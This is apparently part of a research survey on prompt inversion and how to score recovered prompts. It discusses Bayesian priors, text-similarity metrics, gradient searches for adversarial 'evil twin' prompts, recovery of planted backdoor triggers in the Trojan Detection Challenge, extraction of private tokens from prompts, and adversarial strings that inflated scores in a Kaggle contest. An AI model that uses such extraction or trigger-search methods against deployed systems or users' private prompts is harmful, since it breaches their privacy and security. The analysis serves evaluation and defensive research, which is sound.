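Melamed and colleagues measured how closely the recovered prompt's outputs matched the original's. A search that also has to keep its prompt fluent has less freedom to match the outputs, so a somewhat larger divergence is what one would expect. BayesPrompt shows the same trade-off, since its questions made the answers less probable than plain Greedy Coordinate Gradient did. The fluent twins were still closer to the original than GPT-4's guess on 81% of the prompts, compared with 92% for the twins without the penalty. (The penalty as printed in the paper has the wrong sign and would reward improbable strings, but the results suggest that this is only a misprint.)

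They also tried a cruder prior, which banned the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that did not occur in a body of English text. This removed many strange characters without significantly changing the divergence, but the prompts were still hard to read because the English fragments were in a senseless order.

The prior's influence also depends on the amount of output. Suppose a model gives a short answer to the original question with probability 0.05. No prompt can raise that probability above 1, so a gibberish prompt can increase the likelihood by at most a factor of 20, or 3 nats. A single token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 lowers the log prior by about 11.8 nats. With one short answer, the prior therefore easily outweighs any gain in likelihood from gibberish.

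With 100 documents, the evidence from the documents can outweigh the prior. In the star-formation example, the unreadable twin was 11.9 nats per document closer to the original than GPT-4's readable question, which adds up to about 1,190 nats. At roughly 10 to 20 nats per token, the prior would penalize a gibberish twin of around ten tokens by only 100 to 200 nats, so the twin would score higher than GPT-4's question even with the prior at full weight. The original prompt would score higher than both, but the search would have to find it.

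Skapars and colleagues gave their search all the logits for one output token, which in principle already identify the prompt, so the prior can only guide the search. As the table shows, it guides the search well when the original prompt is ordinary text and badly when the prompt consists of random tokens. They call the effect minor, and they applied the prior as a penalty with a weight of only 0.009. Still, on children's stories, the kind of text the forward model was trained on, the share of failures fell from 4.3% to 1.9%. They recommend the penalty only when one can assume that a person wrote the prompt naturally.

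Fluency can also improve a prompt's performance when the prompt has to work for many inputs. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, a small fluency term made prompts more readable and more accurate on the task. Presumably, a search without the term fits the prompt to quirks of the examples used in the search, and some of those quirks don't carry over to new examples.

### When the original prompt was unusual

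A prior chooses among the prompts that fit the output by assuming that the prompt was typical. In the Bogotá example, suppose one user in ten thousand types "Reply with the single word Bogotá", which always produces that output. Given the output "Bogotá", the posterior probability of this prompt is only about 0.01%. Ignoring the prompt is the right choice on average, but an inverter that does so will fail every time somebody has typed it. A planted backdoor trigger is an extreme case, because attackers choose rare strings on purpose.

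More output does not always correct a bad prior. In the earlier table, the posteriors of 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06 that remain after many samples are the priors of the three tied prompts, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the prior swaps the probabilities of the capital and largest-city questions, so that people actually ask about the largest city ten times as often as the capital. The inverter will still choose the capital question and assign it a probability of 59%, but it will be right only 6% of the time.

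An inverter with a strong prior returns a fluent, convincing question whether or not the output supports it. Readers can at least tell that a gibberish prompt is not what somebody typed, but the award and the year in the tennis question look no different from the parts that the answer supports.

The right prior also depends on why someone wants to recover the prompt. Suppose an auditor is investigating a reply because it was harmful. Deliberate attacks probably make up a much larger share of the prompts behind harmful replies than of the prompts in records of ordinary conversations, though those records may describe well what people usually type into a chatbot. With a prior based on them, the auditor would too often conclude that an innocent question had produced the reply.

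## What goes wrong when a recovered prompt is compared with the original

To test an inverter, researchers usually run known prompts through the forward model, give the inverter each output, and score how closely the recovered prompt resembles the original. This score is a reference-based metric, which treats the original as the only right answer. That is correct for the historical question, but for the functional question the original is only one of many right answers, and a prompt that resembles it may still be wrong.

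### Four measures of resemblance

*Exact match* is the share of recovered prompts that are identical to the originals. It treats all other recovered prompts as equally wrong. If the original was "What is the capital of Colombia?", then "Name the capital city of Colombia" scores zero, the same as an unrelated question.

*Token F1* measures shared words. Suppose the recovered prompt has $c$ words, the original has $r$, and they have $k$ in common. Precision is $k/c$, recall is $k/r$, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

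$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{c+r}.$$

Scoring a recovered prompt by word-level F1 assumes that a correct answer uses the same words as the original, that all words matter equally and that their order doesn't matter. "Translate English into French" and "Translate French into English" have an F1 of 1.

*BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, takes some account of order by counting shared runs of one to four words:

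$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big).$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the recovered prompt's $n$-word runs that also occur in the original. $B$ is the brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the recovered prompt is longer than the original and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. The two translation requests share no run of two words, so their BLEU is zero. BLEU is a suitable measure only if a correct answer reuses the original's phrases. Short prompts are also more likely to score zero, because one zero $p_n$ makes the whole score zero unless the software smooths the counts.

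*Embedding cosine similarity* is meant to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Comparing prompts by their embeddings assumes that the embedding model puts two prompts close together if and only if the inquirer would accept one in place of the other.

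All four measures can give a low score to a prompt that works, and all but exact match can give a high score to one that doesn't. The paraphrase "List a couple of methods for aerating the ground" shares no words with the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil", so it scores zero on exact match, F1 and BLEU, though a model would presumably give much the same answer to both. "Name two ways to pollute soil" scores 0.83 on F1 and 0.54 on BLEU against the same instruction.

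### Similar text scores, different outputs

The soil instruction comes from Melamed and colleagues' work on evil twins, which are garbled strings found by searching for prompts that make the original's outputs likely. They compared two candidates with the original: GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", and the twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Each shares only "aerate" and "soil" with the original. The guess has eight words and the original six, so the guess's F1 is $4/14 \approx 0.29$. The twin has six words, so its F1 is $4/12 \approx 0.33$. BLEU without smoothing is zero for both.

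The guess and the twin differ much more in their outputs than in these scores. The KL divergence from the original's output distribution is 19.4 nats for the guess and 3.7 for the twin. One likely reason is that the guess leaves out the number of ways, which affects how long the answer should be. The twin contains "két", Hungarian for "two", and "ways" as part of a longer string, but word-level F1 counts neither as a match.

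Melamed and colleagues print four other examples beside this one. Calculating F1 for all five, ignoring capitals and punctuation, gives the following (divergences in nats):

| Original prompt | Guess: F1 | Guess: KL | Twin: F1 | Twin: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to aerate soil | 0.29 | 19.4 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Problems from using AI | 0.24 | 14.0 | 0.09 | 4.3 |
| Star formation | 0.15 | 16.3 | 0.00 | 4.4 |
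| Data model for a driver | 0.67 | 15.9 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Associations with "eternity" | 0.32 | 12.9 | 0.33 | 3.9 |

The twin has the lower divergence in all five cases, but the guess has the higher F1 score in three of them. In the star example, the guess scores higher because it shares the word "the" with the original. These cases show that F1 is not a reliable way to pick the better prompt. The researchers chose them to illustrate how well twins work, so they can't be used to estimate how often the worse prompt gets the higher F1 score in general.

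Someone asking the historical question might accept the near-tie in the soil example, because both candidates suggest that the user wanted to know about aerating soil, and nobody typed either of them. But the close scores, 0.29 and 0.33, are not evidence that the two prompts work about equally well.

### Scores that don't start at zero

In the experiments of Skapars and colleagues, a cosine similarity of 62 out of 100 means that the recovery failed completely, although the score could be mistaken for partial success.

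One study tested several inverters on random prompts of one to ten tokens. It measured cosine similarity, using an OpenAI embedding model, and partial match, the share of tokens the inverter put in the right position. Given only the output text, a published search method called the Prompt Inversion Attack scored 0.0 on both exact and partial match but 61.5 on cosine similarity.

If 61.5 is the floor for this test, one can rescale the scores so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. Some of the results are:

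| Method and what it observed | Exact match | Partial match | Cosine | Cosine, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA, logits | 79.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 85 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack, logits | 19.7 | 30.6 | 73.3 | 31 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, logits | 11.8 | 29.1 | 72.6 | 29 |
| Trained inverter, logits | 3.9 | 4.0 | 63.1 | 4 |
| SODA, text | 3.6 | 5.2 | 63.8 | 6 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack, text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.5 | 0 |

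The rescaled cosine is almost equal to the partial match. The prompts were random tokens, so the embedding model had hardly any meaning to encode beyond the tokens themselves. On this test, cosine similarity therefore gives about the same information as counting correct tokens, but on a scale that makes every method look better.

Rescaling works only if the floor is known, and the floor depends on the prompts and the kind of wrong answers. Skapars and colleagues ran a second test on 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details such as passwords and identity-card numbers. None of the six methods recovered a whole message. SODA recovered 139 private tokens, under 1% of the total, and its recovered prompts had a cosine similarity of 60.2. The Prompt Inversion Attack recovered two private tokens, the fewest of any method, but its prompts had the highest cosine similarity,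 64.5.

The standard errors of these cosine scores are 0.1 or less, so the four-point gap is not noise. The attack's strings are closer to the messages in the embedding space, but they contain almost none of what an eavesdropper would want. Cosine similarity is therefore the wrong measure of what the attack reveals, even when its standard errors are small.

Exact match did not distinguish the six methods here either, since they all scored zero. The count of private tokens, which the researchers designed for their question, was the useful measure.

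### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that scored the same recovered prompts on both resemblance and function. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 trojans, each a pair of trigger and target strings, by fine-tuning a language model to produce the target when given the trigger. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants received the model's weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to reconstruct the triggers for the other 80.

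The first metric, recall, measured resemblance. Suppose a target has the true triggers $y_1, \dots, y_{10}$ and an entrant proposes $x_1, x_2$ and so on. Each true trigger gets the BLEU score of the proposal that matches it best, and the target's recall is the average of these ten scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{k}\, \text{BLEU}(x_k, y_j).$$

The overall figure is the average over all targets. The second metric, reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measured whether the proposals worked. The organisers gave each proposal to the model, generated an output with greedy decoding, and computed the BLEU score between that output and the target. Both metrics run from 0 to 1.

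Maloyan and colleagues report these results. PEZ, GBDA, UAT and ARCA are published methods that, like Greedy Coordinate Gradient, use gradients to search for a prompt.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

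The winning team's triggers worked almost perfectly, but their recall of 0.167 is no better than random sentences could achieve. Maloyan and colleagues calculate that sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because short phrases match by accident. That range is above the recall of all five published methods. The winning score is therefore not good evidence that the team recovered a sixth of the planted text. Recall pairs each true trigger with its best match among the proposals, which probably raises the score that random sentences get, since every additional proposal is another chance of an accidental overlap. Entrants knew that the choice of proposals mattered. The paper describes adapting the submission to the scoring function, in part with a filter that dropped proposals too similar to one already chosen for the same target.

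The two metrics also rank the methods differently. ARCA has the lowest recall in the table and the second-highest REASR, while UAT is second on recall and last on REASR.

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), returns to the competition and gives the random baseline as 0.14. By that figure, the winners' recall was 0.027 higher than that of random sentences, but by the range in the earlier paper, it may have been no higher. The thesis uses the same competition results and shares its author with the 2024 paper, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Maloyan attributes the gap between recall and REASR to the enormous number of possible triggers and suggests that the gap grows with model size, which nobody has tested on this task.

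The number of possible triggers is only part of the explanation. Maloyan and colleagues also looked at searches that start from a true trigger. In the models used during the competition's development phase, the search easily found other strings that scored better on its objective. The organisers tried to correct this for the final phase, where the search needed more steps but still often found better-scoring strings. When strings close to the true trigger score better than it does, a search for prompts that work can move away from the trigger that was actually used.

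Recall was therefore low because the entrants hadn't found the planted phrases, not because the metric was faulty, although its floor made a score of 0.167 look like progress. Ranking entrants by the average of the two scores was more doubtful. The winning team's average of 0.577 describes neither how well its triggers worked nor how closely they resembled the planted ones. Most participants had a REASR close to 1, so the ranking among them must have depended largely on recall, where the best scores were no better than chance.

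Planted triggers can be recovered exactly, at least occasionally. In preliminary experiments on a model from this benchmark, Skapars and colleagues recovered six triggers word for word, each in under 1,000 search steps. Sampling random sentences would not produce six exact matches. But if the model contained the usual 1,000 triggers, those six would have added at most 0.006 to the average recall, less than the uncertainty about the random baseline.

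### A contest that a fixed sentence nearly won

In 2024 Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, ran a contest called LLM Prompt Recovery. Entrants saw a text and a rewrite of it by Google's Gemma model, and had to guess the instruction Gemma had received, such as "Convert this text into a sea shanty". This is easier than most prompt inversion because entrants already had part of the prompt, the text to be rewritten. *Business Understanding*, a page from one competitor's notes, puts the hidden test set at around 1,300 examples.

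Kaggle scored each guess with what it called sharpened cosine similarity. It computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guess and the true instruction, using a model called sentence-t5-base, and cubed it:

$$\text{score} = \cos(u,v)^3.$$

Cubing the cosine similarity was meant to counteract the overly high scores that wrong answers get from embeddings. It lowers 0.95 to 0.86 and 0.8 to 0.51.

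It didn't counteract them enough. The same competitor's *Solution Summary* reports a score of 0.63 for submitting the same sentence for every example. The sentence, which isn't quite grammatical, is an instruction to "improve this text using the writing style", keep the meaning and change the tone. By comparison, the best model the competitor trained on public data scored 0.60, and the best one trained on the competitor's own data scored 0.62 with a single guess per example.

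Around 2,000 people were making up to five submissions a day, as the summary points out, so somebody was bound to find a fixed sentence that happened to suit the test set. But selection can't fully explain the result. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), the competitor's notes from during the contest, reports that the much plainer "Improve the text to this" scored 0.60. Many submissions that used Mixtral, a large model for its time, scored lower.

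The top score was only a little higher. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, a post by a member of another team, reports a score of 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the leaders, so the winning score was about 0.716. CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024) lists the second-placed team at 0.71. The best entry therefore covered less than a quarter of the distance between the fixed sentence's score and a perfect score.

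Some of that distance had nothing to do with inverting prompts. *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (payanotty, 2024), a set of slides by another entrant, quotes the first-place team's advice to append a meaningless string to every guess, which could raise the score by up to 0.05. The string is mostly "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", repeated. The winners had noticed that repeating the embedding model's end-of-text marker increased similarity scores. Kaggle's version of the software didn't recognise the marker in guesses, so they searched for ordinary text with a similar embedding. If their guesses gained the full 0.05, they would have scored about 0.67 without the string, barely ahead of the fixed sentence.

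### Why vague answers score well

Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, shows how this looks for a single example. Yüksel came eleventh in the contest and later scored several guesses against "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 |
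| Make this text better. | 0.621 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 |
| Improve this text. | 0.604 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 |

The metric handles close paraphrases well. *Iteration 7* similarly reports that when GPT-4 reworded instructions without changing their meaning, the rewordings always scored above 0.70. The metric is less reliable when the recovered prompt is further from the original. An inverter that correctly identifies the output as a song may score lower than one that has worked out nothing and answers "make this text better", even though a person who read the rewritten text and answered "song lyrics" would have understood the task far better.

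A short calculation explains why a vague sentence does so well on average. Scale all embeddings to length one, and let $\mu$ be the average embedding of the original prompts. If someone submits the same guess $g$ for every example, the average cosine similarity is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g \cdot u\,] = g \cdot \mu.$$

The average cosine similarity between the guess and the prompts is largest when $g$ points in the same direction as $\mu$, where it equals $\|\mu\|$, the length of the average vector. If the embeddings of all the prompts point in broadly similar directions, as instructions to rewrite a text presumably do, then $\|\mu\|$ is close to 1 and a guess near the middle scores well against all of them. Cubing the cosine changes the exact scores, but such a guess still scores well. A score of 0.63 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86.

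A guess that is similar to many possible prompts doesn't have to be a sentence. Yüksel wrote a program that goes through the positions of a string one at a time, tries every token in the vocabulary, and keeps whichever gives the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. It produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any ordinary sentence. Yüksel suggests adding a classifier that rejects text that isn't valid English. The classifier would catch this string but would still accept "Make this text better", which is valid English.

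The same calculation applies when the output gives some information about the prompt. Suppose that, given the output, the original is equally likely to be either of two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Choosing one of them gives a cosine of 1 half the time and 0.7 the other half, so the expected score after cubing is $(1 + 0.343)/2 \approx 0.67$. A string whose embedding lies halfway between the two is neither prompt, but its cosine with each is about 0.92, so it always scores about 0.78, which is higher than the expected score from choosing either prompt.

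Exact match rewards the opposite behaviour. As an earlier section explained, an inverter maximises it by naming the most probable prompt. In this example, either candidate has an expected exact match of 50%, while the string in between would get zero. Two inverters with the same information about the prompt can therefore look very different if they were designed for different metrics.

Kaggle entrants found by trial and error that joining several guesses into one answer could raise their scores. In *Solution Summary*, joining four guesses from one model raised the score from 0.62 to 0.64. The final submission joined guesses from several models and scored 0.64 on the public part of the test set, or 0.66 with the fixed sentence added at the end. On the private part, the fixed sentence raised the score from 0.65 to 0.67. The slides by payanotty tentatively suggest that joining guesses helps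 because the embedding model averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so the embedding of the joined guesses is close to the average of their separate embeddings.

Cubing also makes the average score depend on how much the similarities vary. Two guesses with cosines of 0.8 average 0.51 after cubing, while one with a cosine of 1.0 and one with 0.6 average 0.61, though the mean cosine is the same. *Iteration 7* notes this too. Cubing therefore encourages bold guesses somewhat, but evidently not enough to offset the advantage of guesses near the middle.

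### Was the metric to blame for the low scores?

The entrants may not have been very good at recovering prompts, in which case a better metric would also have given them low scores. *Iteration 7* considers this possibility alongside the ambiguity of the task. A trained model scored 0.81 on the competitor's own validation data, where prompts recovered by GPT-4 served as the originals, so the hidden test set seems to have been harder, or at least different. The contest provided only one worked example, so entrants had to guess what sort of instructions the test set contained.

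But some of the instructions were probably impossible to recover. The *Solution Summary* gives two that could produce the same result. One asks in general terms for different wording, and the other tells the model to change "beautiful" to "cute". If Gemma changed only that word, an inverter can't tell which instruction it received. If the inverter guesses the specific instruction when the original was general, a similarity score penalizes it because the embeddings will be far apart, even though both instructions fit everything the inverter saw. The summary's author thinks Kaggle should have used perplexity instead, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, even though it takes more computing.

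The contest scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations, which is a good reason not to read a score of 0.67 as recovery of about two thirds of anything.

### Would more references help?

One could keep the text metrics but compare each recovered prompt with several acceptable prompts and take the best score. The same difficulty arises with systems that write questions to fit a given answer, since one answer fits many questions.

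In the soil example, suppose the researcher adds "List two methods for aerating soil" as a second reference. The recovered prompt "List two methods of aerating soil" now gets a fairer score, because its F1 is 0.83 with the new reference and only 0.33 with the original. The score of "List two methods for polluting soil" also goes from 0.33 to 0.83. With more references, fewer working prompts score badly, but prompts that don't work have more ways to score well. Adding references also raises the floor, as extra proposals do in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

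With exact match, extra references don't cause this problem, provided somebody has checked that each one works. But the list is then only a small sample of the preimage, and no list will cover the thousands of prompts a search might return.

### When the original is the right standard

The failures above mostly come from using resemblance to the original prompt to answer the functional question. The original is the right standard for the historical question, as in the earlier case of a patient's words to a chatbot, and there a different prompt is wrong however well it works.

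For this purpose, exact match has an advantage over the softer scores because vague text doesn't improve it. Kaggle's fixed sentence would have scored zero or close to it, unless some of the hidden instructions happened to be that sentence. An inverter that recovers 20% of a varied set of long prompts word for word must have obtained a good deal of information about them. If the test prompts weren't in its training data, that information can only have come from the output combined with its knowledge of what people tend to write.

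Exact match has a ceiling, and it can still have a floor if some prompts are very common. In the earlier Bogotá example, an inverter that extracted nothing from the output would score 50%, and one that extracted everything the output reveals would score 52.5%, so the two would look equally mediocre. For real prompts the ceiling is usually unknown, so a low exact-match score doesn't show whether the inverter is weak or the prompt is unrecoverable.

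The floor is much easier to estimate for any of these metrics. A researcher can score one generic prompt against all the originals, as Kaggle's entrants did, and score each recovered prompt against an original from a different example. If these mismatched pairs score nearly as high as the correct pairs, the inverter has mostly learned what prompts in the collection look like.

Someone recovering a prompt often needs only parts of it and can decide in advance which parts matter. Skapars and colleagues did this when they counted private tokens. The parts might be the individual rules in a system prompt or the requested form in a rewriting instruction. In the sea shanty example, an inverter that answers "song lyrics" would then get partial credit, because it identifies a song but not a shanty, and one that answers "Make this text better" would get none.

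## Scoring a recovered prompt by what it makes the model produce

Someone who needs a working prompt can test a recovered one by giving it to the forward model and comparing one or more of its outputs with outputs of the original prompt. A score based on this comparison is called a functional metric. A paraphrase of the original prompt can pass this test even though it fails exact match.

### Ways to compare the outputs

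The simplest way to score a recovered prompt is to run it and measure how similar the new output is to the observed one, using BLEU, embedding cosine similarity or any other measure of text similarity. This requires only query access to the forward model, so it also works with commercial services that return just text.

Li and Klabjan use a comparison of this kind to choose among candidates in their method, Reverse Prompt Engineering. They compute ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, between a candidate's output and each of five outputs of the hidden prompt. If the results are $s_1, \dots, s_5$, the candidate's score is

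$$\frac{\text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_5) + \max(s_1,\dots,s_5)}{2}.$$

They include the maximum because a good prompt might lead to an output that resembles only one of the five. They choose the prompt with a functional score, but they evaluate the method with a reference-based metric, the cosine similarity between the recovered prompt and the original. This similarity depends a good deal on the embedding model. On one test set, the method scored 90.1% with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2% with another.

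A second option is to keep the observed output $y$ fixed and compute its likelihood, $P(y \mid x')$, under the recovered prompt $x'$. The evaluator doesn't have to sample anything, but needs the forward model's probability for every token of a text that the evaluator supplies. That usually means having the model's weights. *BayesPO* (2026), a method for finding good instructions, applies the idea to several inputs at once. Given inputs $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and a target output $y_i$ for each, it scores an instruction $\rho$ by

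$$U(\rho) = -\log P(\rho) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(y_i \mid \rho, q_i),$$

where lower is better. The first term is a prior on the instruction, and the sum measures how well the instruction accounts for all $K$ outputs. The targets in *BayesPO* are outputs that somebody wants, not traces of a hidden prompt, but one could use the same formula to score a recovered system prompt on a chatbot's replies to $K$ different users.

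The most demanding option is to compare the two prompts' output distributions, as the work on evil twins did with KL divergence. This requires many outputs of the original prompt and their probabilities under both prompts. A researcher who chose the original prompt for a benchmark can generate these outputs, but an outsider with a single published text can't. If the probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can sample outputs from both prompts and compare the two sets with a statistical test.

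### Prompt scores and response scores side by side

Ye and colleagues score recovered prompts by their resemblance to the originals, which is still common practice. Suhail and colleagues do this too, but they also run the recovered prompts and score the responses. Their main test used 100 ShareGPT prompts. They compared their own method, PTP, with Reverse Prompt Engineering and with three versions of output2prompt, which differ in training data:

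| Method | Prompt BLEU | Response BLEU | Prompt cosine | Response cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 63.1 | 64.9 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt, 30,000 general prompts and 400 from ShareGPT | 40.6 | 33.6 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| output2prompt, 30,000 general prompts | 34.3 | 27.9 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| output2prompt, 400 from ShareGPT | 33.5 | 24.8 | 87.0 | 70.6 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 2.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 | 88.8 |

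Reverse Prompt Engineering has by far the lowest cosine similarity for prompts and the highest for responses, though its lead over PTP on responses is well within the stated margin of error. This pattern makes sense for a method that selects prompts by their outputs. Suhail and colleagues call its response similarity "moderate" and stress its failure to recover the exact wording, which is a fair criticism only if that wording is the goal.

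The last two versions of output2prompt recover prompts that are about equally close to the originals, scoring 87.7 and 87.0, but the responses those prompts produce score 13 points apart.

PTP's averages are harder to interpret because they mix exact recoveries with misses, and the paper's "exact match" column isn't a reliable count of the exact recoveries. An identical prompt has a token F1 of 1, so average F1 should never be lower than exact match, but it is lower in every row. If about 60% of the prompts were identical to the originals and led to the same responses, the other 40% would need a mean cosine similarity of about 65 for prompts and 70 for responses to produce the reported averages.

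The assumption that identical prompts gave identical responses seems reasonable. PTP's responses score 61.8 on exact match, almost as high as its prompts, and sampled responses longer than a few words would rarely agree word for word. So the researchers probably used greedy decoding or something close to it.

On this estimate, the 88.1 mostly reflects prompts that PTP recovered word for word. When PTP doesn't recover the exact wording, its prompts seem to work much worse than those of Reverse Prompt Engineering, which averages 88.8 even though it almost never recovers the wording. This weakens the paper's claim that PTP's alternative prompts are functionally equivalent to the originals.

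In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors. PTP recovered a garbled question about making a market easier for a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Given this prompt, the model offered advice on diversifying suppliers and managing risk. Suhail and colleagues say that this response "aligns closely with the original", but it doesn't address whether firms may coordinate prices. Both responses are numbered lists of business advice, and their embeddings may reflect that similarity more strongly than the missing answer.

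### Asking a model which prompt led to its own text

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses an introspection benchmark to test whether language models can predict or explain their own behaviour without reasoning step by step. The benchmark contains one task for each of the two questions about prompts. The paraphrase-recognition task covers the historical question. A model sees a text it generated and a few versions of the request, and has to pick the version it received.

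The best of ten models, Grok 4.1 Fast, chose correctly 60.7% of the time, and the other nine scored between 36.3% and 47.1%. It is unclear how far these scores are above chance, because the paper is inconsistent about the number of candidates. The main text describes five, the original question and four paraphrases, which would put chance at 20%, but the prompt in the appendix lists only three options, which would put it at 33%. With about 200 test items, a score of 36% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so if there were three options, the weakest models may have been guessing.

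The items were also easier than typical paraphrases because Naphade and colleagues kept only those where the candidate requests had led to sufficiently different responses. They filtered the items to prevent superficial matching, but this also removed the cases where two paraphrases lead to nearly the same text, and where a reader can't tell from the text which request produced it. Accuracy would presumably be lower on an unfiltered set.

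Overall, the paper finds that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, but this may not hold for this task. An unexplained row in the results table, labelled "Self Introspection", gives 39.1% for paraphrase recognition, while the ten named models average 43.4%. If that row shows how models do on their own text, generating it did not help them identify the prompt.

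In the second task, prompt reconstruction, the model must write a prompt that would likely cause it to generate "this exact text". The evaluator runs the proposed prompt and computes the cosine similarity between the new response and the old one. This tests what the prompt produces, although the paper introduces the ability as inferring the hidden input that produced an output. The paper's formal definition selects the prompt that makes the output most probable, with no prior over prompts. Under that definition, a request to repeat the text is an excellent answer, even if nobody would have typed it. The results table has no column for this task, so it doesn't show how often models propose such requests.

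### The noise floor

When the model samples tokens at random, even the original prompt rarely reproduces its own output. The difference between two outputs of the same prompt is the noise floor, and a functional score is hard to interpret without it. A similarity of 0.8 may be poor for a prompt that always produces the same sentence but excellent for one that asks for a poem.

Research on output variety gives some idea of how large the noise floor is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. In the other 21% it was lower, and occasionally far lower, so an evaluator has to measure the noise floor separately for each prompt.

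Jiang and colleagues used their results to argue that language models are worryingly repetitive. Their baseline was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, since any two relevant answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions. They compared responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Depending on the sorting method, between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

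The same objection applies to scores for recovered prompts. Suppose the outputs of a recovered prompt have an average similarity of 0.75 with those of the original. If $s$ is this score, $b$ a baseline and $c$ the original's similarity with itself, one can rescale it as

$$\frac{s-b}{c-b}.$$

Across a set of requests for metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's responses to the same request. With $c = 0.805$, the recovered prompt covers 92% of the distance from the unrelated-request baseline of 0.11, but only 48% from the different-ideas baseline of 0.70. These figures come from different sets of requests, so they only illustrate the method and how much the choice of baseline matters.

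A recovered prompt can even score higher than the original does against itself. If all embeddings are scaled to length one and $\mu$ is the average embedding of the original's outputs, two independent outputs of the original have an expected similarity of $\|\mu\|^2$. If another prompt always leads to an output whose embedding points in the direction of $\mu$, its expected similarity with the original's outputs is $\|\mu\|$, which is larger. When the original scores 0.80 against itself, such a prompt scores about 0.89, even though its outputs have none of the original's variety.

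### Testing for a difference

A test that compares whole sets of outputs can detect this loss of variety. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed one to find out whether a change to a prompt changes a model's responses. It works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ outputs from each of the two prompts.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs from the first prompt, and of every pair that combines an output from the first prompt with one from the second.
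3. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are.
4. Pool the $2k$ outputs, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and measure the gap again. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The method needs only sampled text and an embedding model, and the random splits require no further queries. The similarities are not independent, because each output appears in many pairs, so the method shuffles the outputs instead.

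In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. The gap between GPT-4's responses with and without the instruction was 0.22 for a doctor, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 0.32 for a comedian. A gap of 0.22 could therefore arise by chance, but a researcher who saw only that figure might have concluded that the instruction had changed the responses.

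One could apply the test to prompt inversion by using the original as the first prompt and the recovered prompt as the second. This use is a proposal, since Rauba and colleagues tested deliberate changes to known prompts. If the test finds no difference between the prompts, their output distributions may still differ in a way that the embedding misses or that $k$ samples are too few to reveal. Two different prompts also almost surely have different output distributions, so a test sensitive to every difference would, with enough samples, reject any prompt except the original, however well that prompt worked. For the functional question, it is therefore better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then estimate the actual difference and its uncertainty.

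### How the wrong prompt gets a high score

Most inverters work from a single output, and a prompt can fit that output without fitting the distribution it came from. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the responses included a river and 14% a weaver. Suppose the observed response is about a weaver, and an inverter proposes "Write a metaphor comparing time to a weaver". This prompt will match the observed response better than the original prompt usually does, by either similarity or likelihood. But most of the original's other outputs are about rivers, so comparing the proposed prompt's outputs with twenty of them would reveal the mistake.

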